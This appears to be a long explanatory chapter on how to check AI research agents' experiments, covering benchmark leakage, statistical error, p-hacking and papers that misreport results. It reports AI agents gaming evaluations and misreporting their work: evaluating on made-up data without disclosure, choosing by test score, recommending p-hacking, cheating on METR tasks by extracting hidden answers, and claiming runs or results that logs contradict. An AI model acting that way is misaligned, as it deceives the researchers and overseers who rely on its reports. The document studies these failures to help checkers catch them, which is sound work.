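The choice of metric matters most when the interesting cases are rare. If war breaks out in 10 of 1,000 country-years, a program that always predicts peace is 99% accurate. A benchmark can also contain too few rare cases to show which method is better. One of the 12 civil-war papers, by Blair and Sambanis, used a test set with only 11 outbreaks of war. They reported an AUC of 0.85, but Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95, and the model's lead over four baselines could easily have been due to chance.

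Publicly available test answers are becoming a more serious problem as agents search the web. ProteinGym's test measurements can be downloaded, so it works as a benchmark only if researchers and agents leave them alone. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend that, where possible, an independent party keep the test set secret and run the evaluation. They also warn that communities that do this have tended to focus on one accuracy figure and neglect everything else.

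### Four traps for research agents

Luo and colleagues tested whether agents make these mistakes unprompted, using Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, the system that produced the workshop paper on compositional generalisation. They invented a task so that neither system could rely on remembered answers. In this task, a model sees a row of coloured shapes and must accept or reject it according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red".

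To test how agents choose benchmarks, researchers made 20 data sets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names, shuffled them and asked each agent to pick four. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist-v2 chose evenly across five levels of difficulty when it saw only the names. When it also saw the best existing score on each data set, 47% of its choices came from the easiest level, up from 18%.

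To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A model that had learned the hidden rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70%, because its correct predictions would not match the flipped labels. A much higher score would suggest that the agent had used the test labels. They found no such use in 20 runs of each system, but The AI Scientist-v2 reported scores of 97% or 100% in four runs. In those runs it had evaluated its method on a subset of the data or on data it had made up, and its papers did not always disclose this. The perfect scores probably came from made-up data, since any sizeable subset would still have contained wrong labels.

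*DiscoveryAgent* reports the same behaviour with real data. The AI Scientist-v2 was given star and protein measurements but did not use them, and it often built its methods on synthetic data. Its star classifier scored 63%, while the other agents' classifiers scored between 81% and 86%. The system was designed to find its own data, which may explain the behaviour.

In the metric experiment, Luo and colleagues arranged the wrong labels so that one metric would look worse than the other. Agent Laboratory reported only the first-listed metric in 20 runs. That metric was the less flattering one in half of those runs, so the agent was not choosing metrics to look good. When the prompt listed the other metric first, the agent usually reported both. The AI Scientist-v2 reported neither metric in 16 of 40 runs and used measures of its own choice instead.

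The last trap concerned how an agent chooses which experiment to write up. Luo and colleagues offered each system five candidates, ranked by their results on the training data and on validation data, which researchers use to compare versions during development. They then reversed the test scores, so that the worst candidate had the best test score. The AI Scientist-v2 never picked the worst candidate before the reversal, but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Once an agent has used the test score to choose, that score is no longer a fair estimate of performance on new data.

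Both systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may avoid some of these traps. Leakage still happens with newer models, though. The agent that downloaded the ProteinGym test data ran on the much newer Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

The benefit of giving a language-model reviewer the logs and code as well as the paper varied with the fault, as these results from Luo and colleagues show:

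| Fault | Faulty projects caught: paper only | Faulty projects caught: with logs and code | Sound projects flagged: paper only | Sound projects flagged: with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Leakage | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |

When the reviewer had only the paper, it flagged more sound projects than leaky ones for leakage. Its results improved greatly with logs and code, perhaps partly because the leaks were crude. Luo and colleagues had planted them by editing the code so that the training set included the test set, and had changed the logs to match. A file of predictions with a hidden link to the test data would be harder to spot. With logs and code, false alarms about selection by test score rose slightly. False alarms about easy benchmarks remained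 the most common, probably because no single line of code shows whether a benchmark was too easy for the question.

### Questions to ask about a comparison

Kapoor and Narayanan want researchers to make the case against leakage themselves, by answering 21 questions on a form that accompanies the paper. They report that the form would have exposed the leakage in all four civil-war papers, though they already knew those errors when they tried it. They also concede that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, and that a wrong answer may reassure a reviewer. With an agent-run experiment, a checker should therefore look for the answers in the trace and not settle for the agent's own account. These questions apply to almost any comparison:

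- **How many test examples did the program score, and where did they come from?** Comparing the number with the size of the official test set takes a minute, and can expose subsets and made-up data.
- **Would the model have every input at the moment of prediction?** Someone who knows the field should read the list of inputs, starting with the ones the model relies on most.
- **Could a test example, or a close relative of one, have reached the training data?** Besides searching for duplicates, the checker should ask whether the split keeps each patient, protein family or time period on one side, and whether the researcher prepared the data before splitting it.
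- **Are the answers online?** If they are and the agent had internet access, the checker needs the record of downloads.
- **How well does the most trivial rule do?** "Same as last year" and "always the commonest answer" cost nothing to run.
- **Does the baseline's score match the best one that anybody else has published for it?** If it is much lower, the checker should find out why before believing any gain.
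- **Did both methods get the same conditions?** These include the prompt, the scoring program, the effort spent on tuning and, where speed is the claim, the accuracy.
- **Who chose the benchmark and the metric, and when?** A choice made after the results came in needs a reason that does not depend on them.

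## Chance, repeated trials and selective analysis

A comparison can hold up against all of these questions and still mislead, because one method can beat another by luck alone. The risk is greater when experiments are easy to run, since an agent that tries a hundred versions of a method overnight will get some high scores by chance and may mistake them for real improvements.

### How much luck a score contains

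Suppose a model can answer half of all questions of a certain kind. A test contains only some of those questions, so the model may get 12 out of 30 right on one test and 18 out of 30 on another. The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the true value. For $n$ questions and a share $p$ of correct answers, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% correct, the standard error is about 9 percentage points for 30 questions and about 2 for 500. A score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time, so a score of 50% on 30 questions is compatible with any true value from 32% to 68%.

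The formula assumes that the questions are independent of each other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong, so the test contains less evidence than the number of questions suggests. The remedy is to treat each passage as a cluster $c$. If $s_i$ is the score on question $i$ and $\bar{s}$ is the average score, the formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them:

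$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(s_i-\bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

When Anthropic's models were tested on DROP, the simple formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points and the clustered formula gave 1.34, about three times as much.

Language models also generate text partly at random, so the same model can score differently on the same questions when the random seed changes. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small models 20 times each on three sets of maths problems. The scores typically varied by 5 to 15 points from seed to seed, and they varied most on the smallest sets. One of these, AIME'24, has only 30 problems, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 points. Even when averaged over seeds, the same model's score differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters.

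Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested several published methods with ten seeds each. Their starting model averaged 28.7% on AIME'24. The reported gains for a method called Open-RS were 10 to 15% on several benchmarks, but in the retest its three versions scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, and none of these gains was distinguishable from chance. Of the methods that applied reinforcement learning to this model, only DeepScaleR showed solid gains across the benchmarks.

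More seeds remove only part of the luck. If a model answers each question $K$ times, Miller's formula for the squared standard error is

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{questions}} + \frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{K}\right)$$

where $V_{\text{questions}}$ measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model, and $V_{\text{answers}}$ how much its answers to the same question vary. Repeating the questions shrinks only the second term. In one of Miller's examples, a second answer to each question cuts the total by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

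The choice of questions can therefore still mislead after ten seeds. A method called LIMR raised a model's score from 20.7% to 30.7% on the 2024 AIME problems, but the score fell from 8.7% to 7.8% on the 2025 problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw the same pattern in several methods and attributed it to overfitting, meaning that a method improves scores on one test more than it improves the general skill. The 2025 problems are also harder, which may explain some of the difference.

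### Comparing two methods on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, a checker should compare them question by question. Suppose that on 200 questions model A scores 70% and model B scores 65%. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives the 5-point gap a standard error of 4.7 points, so it could easily be luck. But both models get the easy questions right and the hardest ones wrong, and those questions reveal nothing about which model is better. If $a$ is the number of questions that only A got right and $b$ the number that only B got right, the standard error of the gap is

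$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a+b-\frac{(a-b)^2}{n}}$$

With $a=15$ and $b=5$, the standard error is 2.2 points. The gap is now more than twice that, which is reasonable evidence that A is better.

Miller applies these methods to two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought leads on two of three benchmarks, by about three points each, and Galleon leads on the third by 2.5 points. Only Galleon's lead, on 5,000 maths problems, is larger than chance would explain. One of Dreadnought's leads comes from only 164 questions, and the other comes from 250 questions that the benchmark repeats in ten languages.

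The same mathematics shows how many questions a test needs. To detect a true gap $\delta$ in 80% of cases, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a test needs about

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\omega^2}{\delta^2}$$

questions, where $\omega^2$ is the variance of the question-by-question differences. With Miller's value of 1/9, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions. A 30-question test can reliably detect only gaps of about 17 points, even if the models' answers never vary.

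*evalci* (2026), which presents a program for these calculations, notes that most work on evaluation has reported scores without any error bar. Reported standard errors may also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation software understates them by 40 to 60%. If the true standard error is twice the reported one, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time will raise one about 33% of the time.

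### The more tries, the more false positives

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. A single test of a worthless idea therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive. For $k$ independent tests of worthless ideas, the chance of at least one false positive is

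$$1-0.95^k$$

which is 64% for 20 tests. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result would need a p-value below 0.0025, which brings the overall risk back to about 5%.

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, data on the behaviour of 100 people and asked for interesting patterns. The agent tested every pair of variables and reported the strongest link, between more education and fewer leisure activities, with a p-value of 0.019. Ten unrelated variables would make 45 pairs, and if the 45 tests were independent, at least one would reach a p-value that low by chance 58% of the time. The agent called its analysis exploratory, but a reader who saw only the p-value would greatly overestimate the evidence for the link.

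Comparing several models raises the same issue, because six models make 15 pairs. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, scored six models on 1,497 shared questions and found that claims about their ranking held up only in an analysis that paired the models' results by question and corrected for the number of comparisons.

Choosing the highest score has a similar effect even if nobody calculates a p-value. Among 100 equally good variants whose scores vary independently, the best one will score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average. If each variant has a true accuracy of 50%, the best one will score about 56% on a test with 500 questions and over 70% on a test with 30.

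### How many positive findings are true

Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 50 really work. Their experiments detect a real effect 80% of the time (this rate is called the power), so they find 40 of the 50. At a 5% threshold, the 950 worthless ideas produce 47.5 false positives on average. Only 40 of the 87.5 positive findings are true, or 46%. In general, if a share $r$ of the ideas work and the threshold is $\alpha$,

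$$\text{share of positive findings that are true} = \frac{r\times\text{power}}{r\times\text{power}+(1-r)\times\alpha}$$

This argument is best known from John Ioannidis's 2005 paper "Why most published research findings are false". The argument doesn't depend on fraud or on errors in the individual experiments.

Cheap agent runs can lower the share of positive findings that are true in two ways. Researchers will test their most promising ideas when experiments are expensive, but with agents they can test unlikely ones too. If they test 10,000 ideas and only 100 work, they get 80 true positives and 495 false ones, so the share is 14%. Agents can also try each idea several times. With five independent attempts at each of the original 1,000 ideas, practically all 50 real effects produce at least one positive result, but so do about 215 ideas that don't work, and the share falls to 19%.

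Cheap runs also make it easier to repeat an experiment. If the researchers in the first example repeat each positive finding once on new data, about 32 true findings and 2.4 false ones remain, so 93% are true. This works only if the repetition does not share a bug or leak with the original.

### Agents that search for significance

P-hacking means changing the analysis until the p-value falls below the threshold. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes it in an agent that Meta built for its staff. The agent helps them fetch and interpret the results of tests in which Meta shows some users the old version of a product and others a changed one. Conventional code calculates every number so that the agent can't invent one, but the agent picks the procedures.

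This safeguard does not prevent p-hacking, because each number can be correct even if the agent chose it for being favourable. In "a number of sessions" (Daley and colleagues don't say how many), the agent recommended p-hacking techniques, such as leaving out days with bad results. Some users asked for this directly. One wanted to know whether the result was significant in any seven-day period. Testing four separate weeks alone gives a 19% chance of a false positive, and a 28-day experiment contains 22 overlapping seven-day periods. Another user had found that dropping a particular date would make the result significant, and asked the agent for valid reasons to drop it.

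Each of these searches would once have taken an analyst hours, which limited how many anyone tried. Meta now audits finished sessions for such searches, and for decisions to extend an experiment after seeing the results. Extending an experiment is risky because each look at the results is another chance to stop on a lucky one. Someone who checks at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result has a 14% risk of a false positive.

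In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same American health survey and told both to make only defensible choices. They asked one to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other to find no link. Both succeeded, with p-values of 0.0006 and 0.855.

The two results conflict less than they appear to from their p-values. The first agent estimated that each extra 10 units of vitamin D went with a depression score 0.045 points lower, on a scale of 0 to 27. In the same units, the second agent's 95% interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the effect the first one found. A checker should compare the estimates and their intervals before deciding that two studies disagree.

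### Many agents, one data set

Human experts also disagree about the same data. In a 2018 study, 29 teams examined whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of this and nine did not. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated the exercise with AI agents in 4,946 runs across the football data and two other data sets. They specified the quantity to estimate but left the rest of the method open, and gave the agents different attitudes in their instructions. Another language model read the record of each run and rejected a third of the runs as invalid.

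The remaining analyses still disagreed, sometimes about the direction of the effect. Depending on the data set, the share that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when the instructions encouraged p-hacking than when they described the hypothesis as implausible. Describing it as plausible made only a modest difference.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, got a larger effect by varying only the opinions they assigned to agents. For one of their four questions, whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state, they told 20 agents to hold a favourable view of immigration and 20 an unfavourable one, and asked all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 analyses in ten rounds and reported one. The difference between the two groups' average estimates was 72% as large as the difference between human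 researchers with opposing views. The gap between the agent groups shrank but remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that no real link could exist.

The two groups barely differed in the first round. The gap grew as the agents decided what to try next, and grew again when each agent picked its final analysis. For example, two agents found nearly the same negative link. The agent with the unfavourable view took it as evidence that immigration reduces support, while the other blamed differences between countries and adjusted for them. This search may explain why opinions mattered more here than in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, whose agents did not have to work through 100 analyses and choose one.

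A reviewer who sees only the final analysis is unlikely to notice the selection. A language-model reviewer passed 86% of the reports, and at least two of three human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40. The experts often disagreed, so passing was weak evidence of quality, but the reviewers passed reports from both sides at similar rates. Bertran and colleagues gave their reviewer the full record of each run, and it rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest encouragement to p-hack, against 23% of those with neutral instructions. These agents had searched more blatantly, so access to the full record may not fully explain the result.

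Other evidence suggests that agents' conclusions can vary more than their numerical results. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) also gave agents the immigration question. According to Vaughan (2026), in *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias*, a prompt that pushed for confirmation raised the share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported from 10% to 90%, while the statistical analysis stayed the same. The agents changed which results they reported. Even without such pressure, a single run shows only one of the conclusions an agent might reach. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that identical prompts and settings led to different results, and recommends many runs with models from at least two providers.

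### One model, three time horizons

A single decision about the analysis can matter more than all the random error. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, measured OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count such attempts:

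| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks: three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheats. Its success rate is 30% if the cheats count as failures, 50% if the tester discards them and 70% if they count as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so the rule for counting cheats can change it a lot.

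Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheats as failures can understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes measures a different skill. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the tasks take people a day at most, so the two higher figures depend on extrapolation. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, but someone who wanted the model to look weak or strong could still quote one of them without stating anything false.

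### Fixed plans, fresh test data and complete logs

The most direct protection is to choose the analysis before seeing the results. Researchers call this preregistration if they also file the plan where others can check its date. The plan should state the main metric, the number of runs, the rules for excluding data and the test that will decide the question. METR's standard rule gave part of this protection, because it determined which figure was the main one regardless of this model's results. Researchers running drug trials also specify their main analysis in advance.

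A vague plan leaves agents too many choices. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, the opposing agents still diverged when all of them had to estimate the same quantity. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents a detailed plan, the documented method of one human team from the football study, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. An agent can also explore the data in minutes and then write a "plan" that fits what it found, so the checker needs the trace to confirm that the plan came first and that the agent followed it.

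An untouched final test set guards against lucky results when selecting among many variants. In the earlier example with 500 questions, the best of 100 equal variants scored about 56% by luck. On 500 new questions, it would fall back to about 50%. This works only while nobody uses the new questions to choose anything. The agents in the study by Luo and colleagues broke this rule when they could see the test scores. Bertran and colleagues cite theoretical work by Dwork and others showing that reusing the same data can cause overfitting even if each step looks sound.

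With a log of every run, a checker can count the attempts and correct for their number. Agents can keep such a log automatically, which human researchers rarely do. The log is incomplete, though, if the user starts 20 separate sessions and submits the record of only one. The checker also has to decide which runs count as attempts, since many runs in a long log only test whether the code works.

These remedies suit work where the question has already been chosen. Exploratory work aims to find out what to ask, and a fixed plan would prevent useful discoveries. Meta's agent, for example, traced a strange metric to double counting in ten minutes by searching freely through the data. Daley and colleagues therefore let people look anywhere when debugging, but want product launch decisions to rest on metrics, criteria and a duration fixed beforehand. In machine learning, a researcher can often follow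 this rule by treating an exploratory result as a hypothesis and testing it with new seeds and new questions.

New data are not always available, for example when researchers study the history of immigration and cannot rerun it to get a second sample. Fa and Culjak suggest using agents to challenge a claim as well as to support it, so that each result comes with the best attempt to refute it. They concede that reanalysing old data cannot replace an experiment designed to distinguish between two explanations.

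Miao and colleagues propose measuring how unusual the reported analysis is. They have agents with different opinions produce many analyses, keep those that pass review, and calculate an "m-value" for the reported result $t$:

$$m = 2\times\min(\text{share of analyses with results} \le t,\ \text{share with results} \ge t)$$

For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues kept 4,392 analyses, at a cost of about $100. If 100 of these had results at least as high as the reported one, its m-value would be about 0.05. Of the analyses that human researchers had reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random choice. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents never tried, which may also have made them look extreme. The m-value measures how typical an analysis is, and a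 typical analysis can be wrong. If most agents overlook the same source of bias, an analysis that corrects for it may have a low m-value.

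## Reports that claim more than was done or shown

An agent can choose a sound analysis, carry it out correctly and still misreport it in the paper. Suppose an agent tests a new method for classifying X-ray images from one hospital. It trains the model with three seeds, and the logs record accuracies of 79%, 80% and 84%, a mean of 81%. The agent could write that it used ten seeds when it ran only three. It could give the mean as 83%, which contradicts the logs, or report the best seed's 84% as the mean. It could also report every number correctly but conclude that the method works in all hospitals, when it tested the method on images from only one.

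These faults need different checks. Counting the runs in the trace shows that seeds are missing. Searching the logs for 83% finds nothing, which shows that the mean was invented. Searching for 84% does find a match, so the checker also has to see what that figure measured. A reader can check the conclusion about hospitals everywhere without the logs, by comparing it with the data the agent used.

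### Fifteen open problems and no acceptable paper

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the code and logs behind agents' papers support what the papers claim. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published any of these, so an agent could not look up the answer. One task was to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

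Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and a full statement of what a successful follow-up had to contain. It had no time limit and could return to its work for up to five rounds. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, for a total of 135.

Every paper had to meet three conditions. Integrity meant that the paper, code and logs agreed and the agent had done the work it described. Completeness meant that the agent had supplied every required file and record. Sufficiency meant that the work met the scientific standard set by the original paper's author.

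No paper met all three conditions, and 114 of the 135 failed on integrity. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed the integrity condition, as did 6 of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 4 of Claude Opus 5.5's. None of the other six agents' papers passed it. One of Astra's papers was also complete, but no paper fully reached the original author's standard.

The 114 papers had the following faults, and many had several:

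| Integrity fault | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper does not match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the record | 85 |
| The agent claims to have completed work that it did not do | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The baseline's results are wrong | 15 |
| The agent typed in results and presented them as computed | 2 |

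Counting only the 21 papers with misleading comparisons or conclusions misses some overclaims, because Lee and colleagues assessed the quality of the analysis under a different condition, which 104 papers did not meet.

An agent can falsely report that work is complete without intending to deceive. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but the script that launched the runs left out one of the settings. The agent then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, but gave it the launch script's list of runs instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. The agent also relied on this program in its later reviews.

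Lee and colleagues read the traces of 64 papers and found similar leniency in 58 of them. The agent had treated a narrow check as proof that it had met a broad requirement, or had accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 21 traces, the agent had replaced the required work with something smaller or easier without permission, much like the implementation drift Trehan and Chopra described. To catch either fault, a checker should compare the list of finished runs with the plan, not with a list the agent made later.

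Many of the mismatches are small. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reviewed the reasons recorded for each failure. One agent claimed 400 passes through the training data, but its logs record 320. Another claimed to have run ten seeds but ran nine. A third described a term in its model that the final simulation never applied.

An earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench (Chen and colleagues, 2025), gave agents 201 research topics taken from machine learning workshops. According to Lee and colleagues, its coding agents produced fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80% of tasks. That is close to the 84% of papers that failed on integrity in the newer study, but the two figures measure different things. An invalidated result may come from an honest mistake in the experiment, while the integrity condition also covers a correct experiment that the paper describes wrongly.

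### The strict rule and the judge

A paper passed the integrity condition only if it passed every item on a list tailored to its task. The lists averaged about 18 items. If an agent gets each item right 95% of the time, and the items are independent, the share of its papers that pass is

$$0.95^{18} \approx 0.40$$

A small difference in the share of integrity items passed therefore becomes a large difference in the share of papers passed. Astra passed 97.8% of its items and 73% of its papers, while Opus 5.5 passed 90.4% of its items and 27% of its papers.

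Lee and colleagues also counted the papers that passed at least 90% of the items, which allows one failure on a list of 18. Under this rule, 31 papers pass on integrity instead of 21: 13 by Astra and 9 each by Sol and Opus 5.5. The other six agents still have none, because they failed between a third and almost half of their items. So only the three best agents had papers that failed because of the strict rule.

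The strict rule has more effect on the finding that no paper was good enough. With the 90% threshold, 12 papers reach the original author's standard. Completeness also depended heavily on records. A paper's science may be right even if records are missing, and 128 papers lacked some that the task required, such as a dated plan written before the evaluation or a training log for each seed.

GPT-6 Astra, the agent with the best results, also did the grading. It graded every paper four times, and an item passed only if at least three of the four verdicts were positive. The verdict on integrity differed between repeats for only 11 papers. Random error is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but this consistency doesn't rule out bias in the judge.

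To test the judge, Lee and colleagues asked the original authors to review three of the agents' papers each, without telling them which agent had written which. The judge's assessments matched all 41 of the authors' comments on whether a paper had achieved its goal. On scientific quality, they matched 64% of the comments that the judge's list of items covered. The test provides little evidence about the 114 integrity failures, because Lee and colleagues did not ask the authors to compare the paper with the code and logs. It also provides no evidence about possible favouritism towards Astra, because the authors reviewed only papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

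Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and lists. It passed 12 of them on integrity, while Astra had passed 6. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight agents last, so the order of the groups is better supported than any exact pass rate.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

When a number in an agent's paper has no support, the agent may have invented it or copied it from the wrong place. To find out which is more common, Alfaqeeh and colleagues searched the agent's result files for the sources of 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, 158 had a proper source and 53 did not.

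Of those 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the agent's files, but for a different experiment, metric or run. The other 6 did not appear at all. Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers have a wrong source, after correcting for a sample that was not representative of all the numbers in the papers. In one paper, the number reported as the new method's error was the standard deviation of a different run. In another, a score reported for the new method belonged to the baseline. A third reported that a quantum circuit grew by a factor of 1.57, but the only match in the agent's files was a record of a step taking 1.57 seconds.

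Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the typical failure is misattribution rather than invention, but another of their results weakens this conclusion. They changed the last digits of 1,351 reported numbers to make each one wrong, and 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the agent's files. Result files contain so many values that almost any two- or three-digit number will appear in them. At that rate, if the agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, about 47 would have matched by coincidence, and 47 did match.

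The match with the timing line looks like such a coincidence. The standard deviation given in place of an error looks more like a real mix-up, so the matches probably include both coincidences and real mix-ups. The 6 numbers with no match may not be invented either, since an agent can calculate a value while writing and never save it. The study covers only numbers, so it does not make the false claims of completed work in 68 papers any less serious.

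The finding about coincidental matches is more useful to a checker than the 81% figure. The obvious test is to search the files for a reported number, but between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers passed it.

### Tracing a sentence to a line in the record

A better test asks which result a sentence describes, and then whether that result has the reported value. One of the agents' physics papers contains a sentence saying that the half-chain entropy in the high-density case rises to 0.8749 bits "at 4.0". (This entropy measures how strongly the two halves of a simulated chain depend on each other.) A checker can trace the sentence as follows:

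1. **List what the sentence asserts.** It names a quantity (half-chain entropy), a unit (bits), a case (high density, at 4.0) and a value (0.8749).
2. **Search only files that the experiment wrote.** Logs and result tables count as evidence. The agent's notes, its code and drafts of the paper do not, because a number there may never have come from a run.
3. **Compare the values after rounding.** Two entries in this agent's files match. The better one is 0.87487, which rounds to 0.8749.
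4. **Read the label.** The entry's label is "half_chain_entropy_bits", so the quantity and the unit agree with the sentence.
5. **Confirm the case.** The label does not mention density, so the checker should open the file and see which settings the run used.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that automates most of these steps. It collects the set $C$ of words around the number in the paper and the set $E$ of words in the entry's label, line and file path, then scores the overlap:

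$$\text{score} = \frac{|C\cap E|}{\sqrt{|C\cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

If the sentence has 9 distinct words, the entry has 4 and they share 3, they have 10 distinct words in total, so the score is $3/(\sqrt{10}\times\sqrt{9})$, or 0.32. The program also scores ten nearby false values, here from 0.8739 to 0.8759. It certifies the number only if the score is at least 0.12 and no false value scores as high. The entropy sentence scored 0.38 and passed.

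Another agent reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder, a part of a network that converts its input into a more useful form. The value 0.1000 occurs 24 times in that agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting, with a score of 0.11, so the program did not certify the reported number. The people who labelled the numbers also judged that its source was wrong.

Of the 85 numbers that the program certified, 78 had a proper source according to the human labels. But it certified only about a quarter of all numbers, and most of the others also had a proper source. A failed trace is therefore a reason to look further, not evidence of misconduct. A language model given the same evidence recognised far more of the properly sourced numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 with a wrong source.

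Tracing a reported number to the record shows only that the record contains it. The number could still be a default value that the code substituted when a calculation failed.

The program also gives a rough comparison of agents. It certified 76% of the numbers in Astra's papers and 63% in Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Opus 5.5 had done well with the judge, but only 14% of its numbers were certified. The judge looked at only two or three questions about numbers per paper, mostly on headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that Opus 5.5 reports its headline numbers correctly and is careless with the rest, but they would need to label more of its numbers to confirm this. A checker should therefore trace some randomly chosen numbers as well as those in the abstract.

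### Conclusions broader than the evidence

A paper's conclusion can claim too much even when every number in the paper traces to the right run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe two examples in detail. For each, they gave an agent the central question of a conference paper that was not yet public, then asked authors of that paper to grade the agent's attempt as conference reviewers. They call this a shadow evaluation. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data.

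The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls and a separate allowance for computing. They did all the engineering without human help, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to their computing environment. Both papers still failed, the persona paper with a score of 2 out of 6 and the detector paper with a score of 1.

The agent working on the detector question tried six approaches, mostly on artificially altered data, and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. It then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap", because the failure of a few signals does not show that every signal must fail.

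The small scale of the tests makes the conclusion weaker still. Suppose a detector is right 60% of the time where guessing is right 50% of the time, and the agent tests it on 20 data sets. To beat guessing at the usual 5% threshold, it must be right on at least 15, which a detector this good manages only 13% of the time. If all six approaches were this good and the tests were independent, the chance that all six would fail is

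$$0.87^6 \approx 0.45$$

Six failures in a row would be unsurprising even if every approach worked. Researchers call such tests underpowered. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent, so they could have afforded to do more.

Each agent could send its draft to a separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance. This reviewer raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later. It pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not rule out a better one, and that the agent in the persona study had picked traits that suited its method. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They seldom ran a stronger experiment, and neither started again with a new approach. David Africa, who graded the persona paper, found it "dense and heavily hedged".

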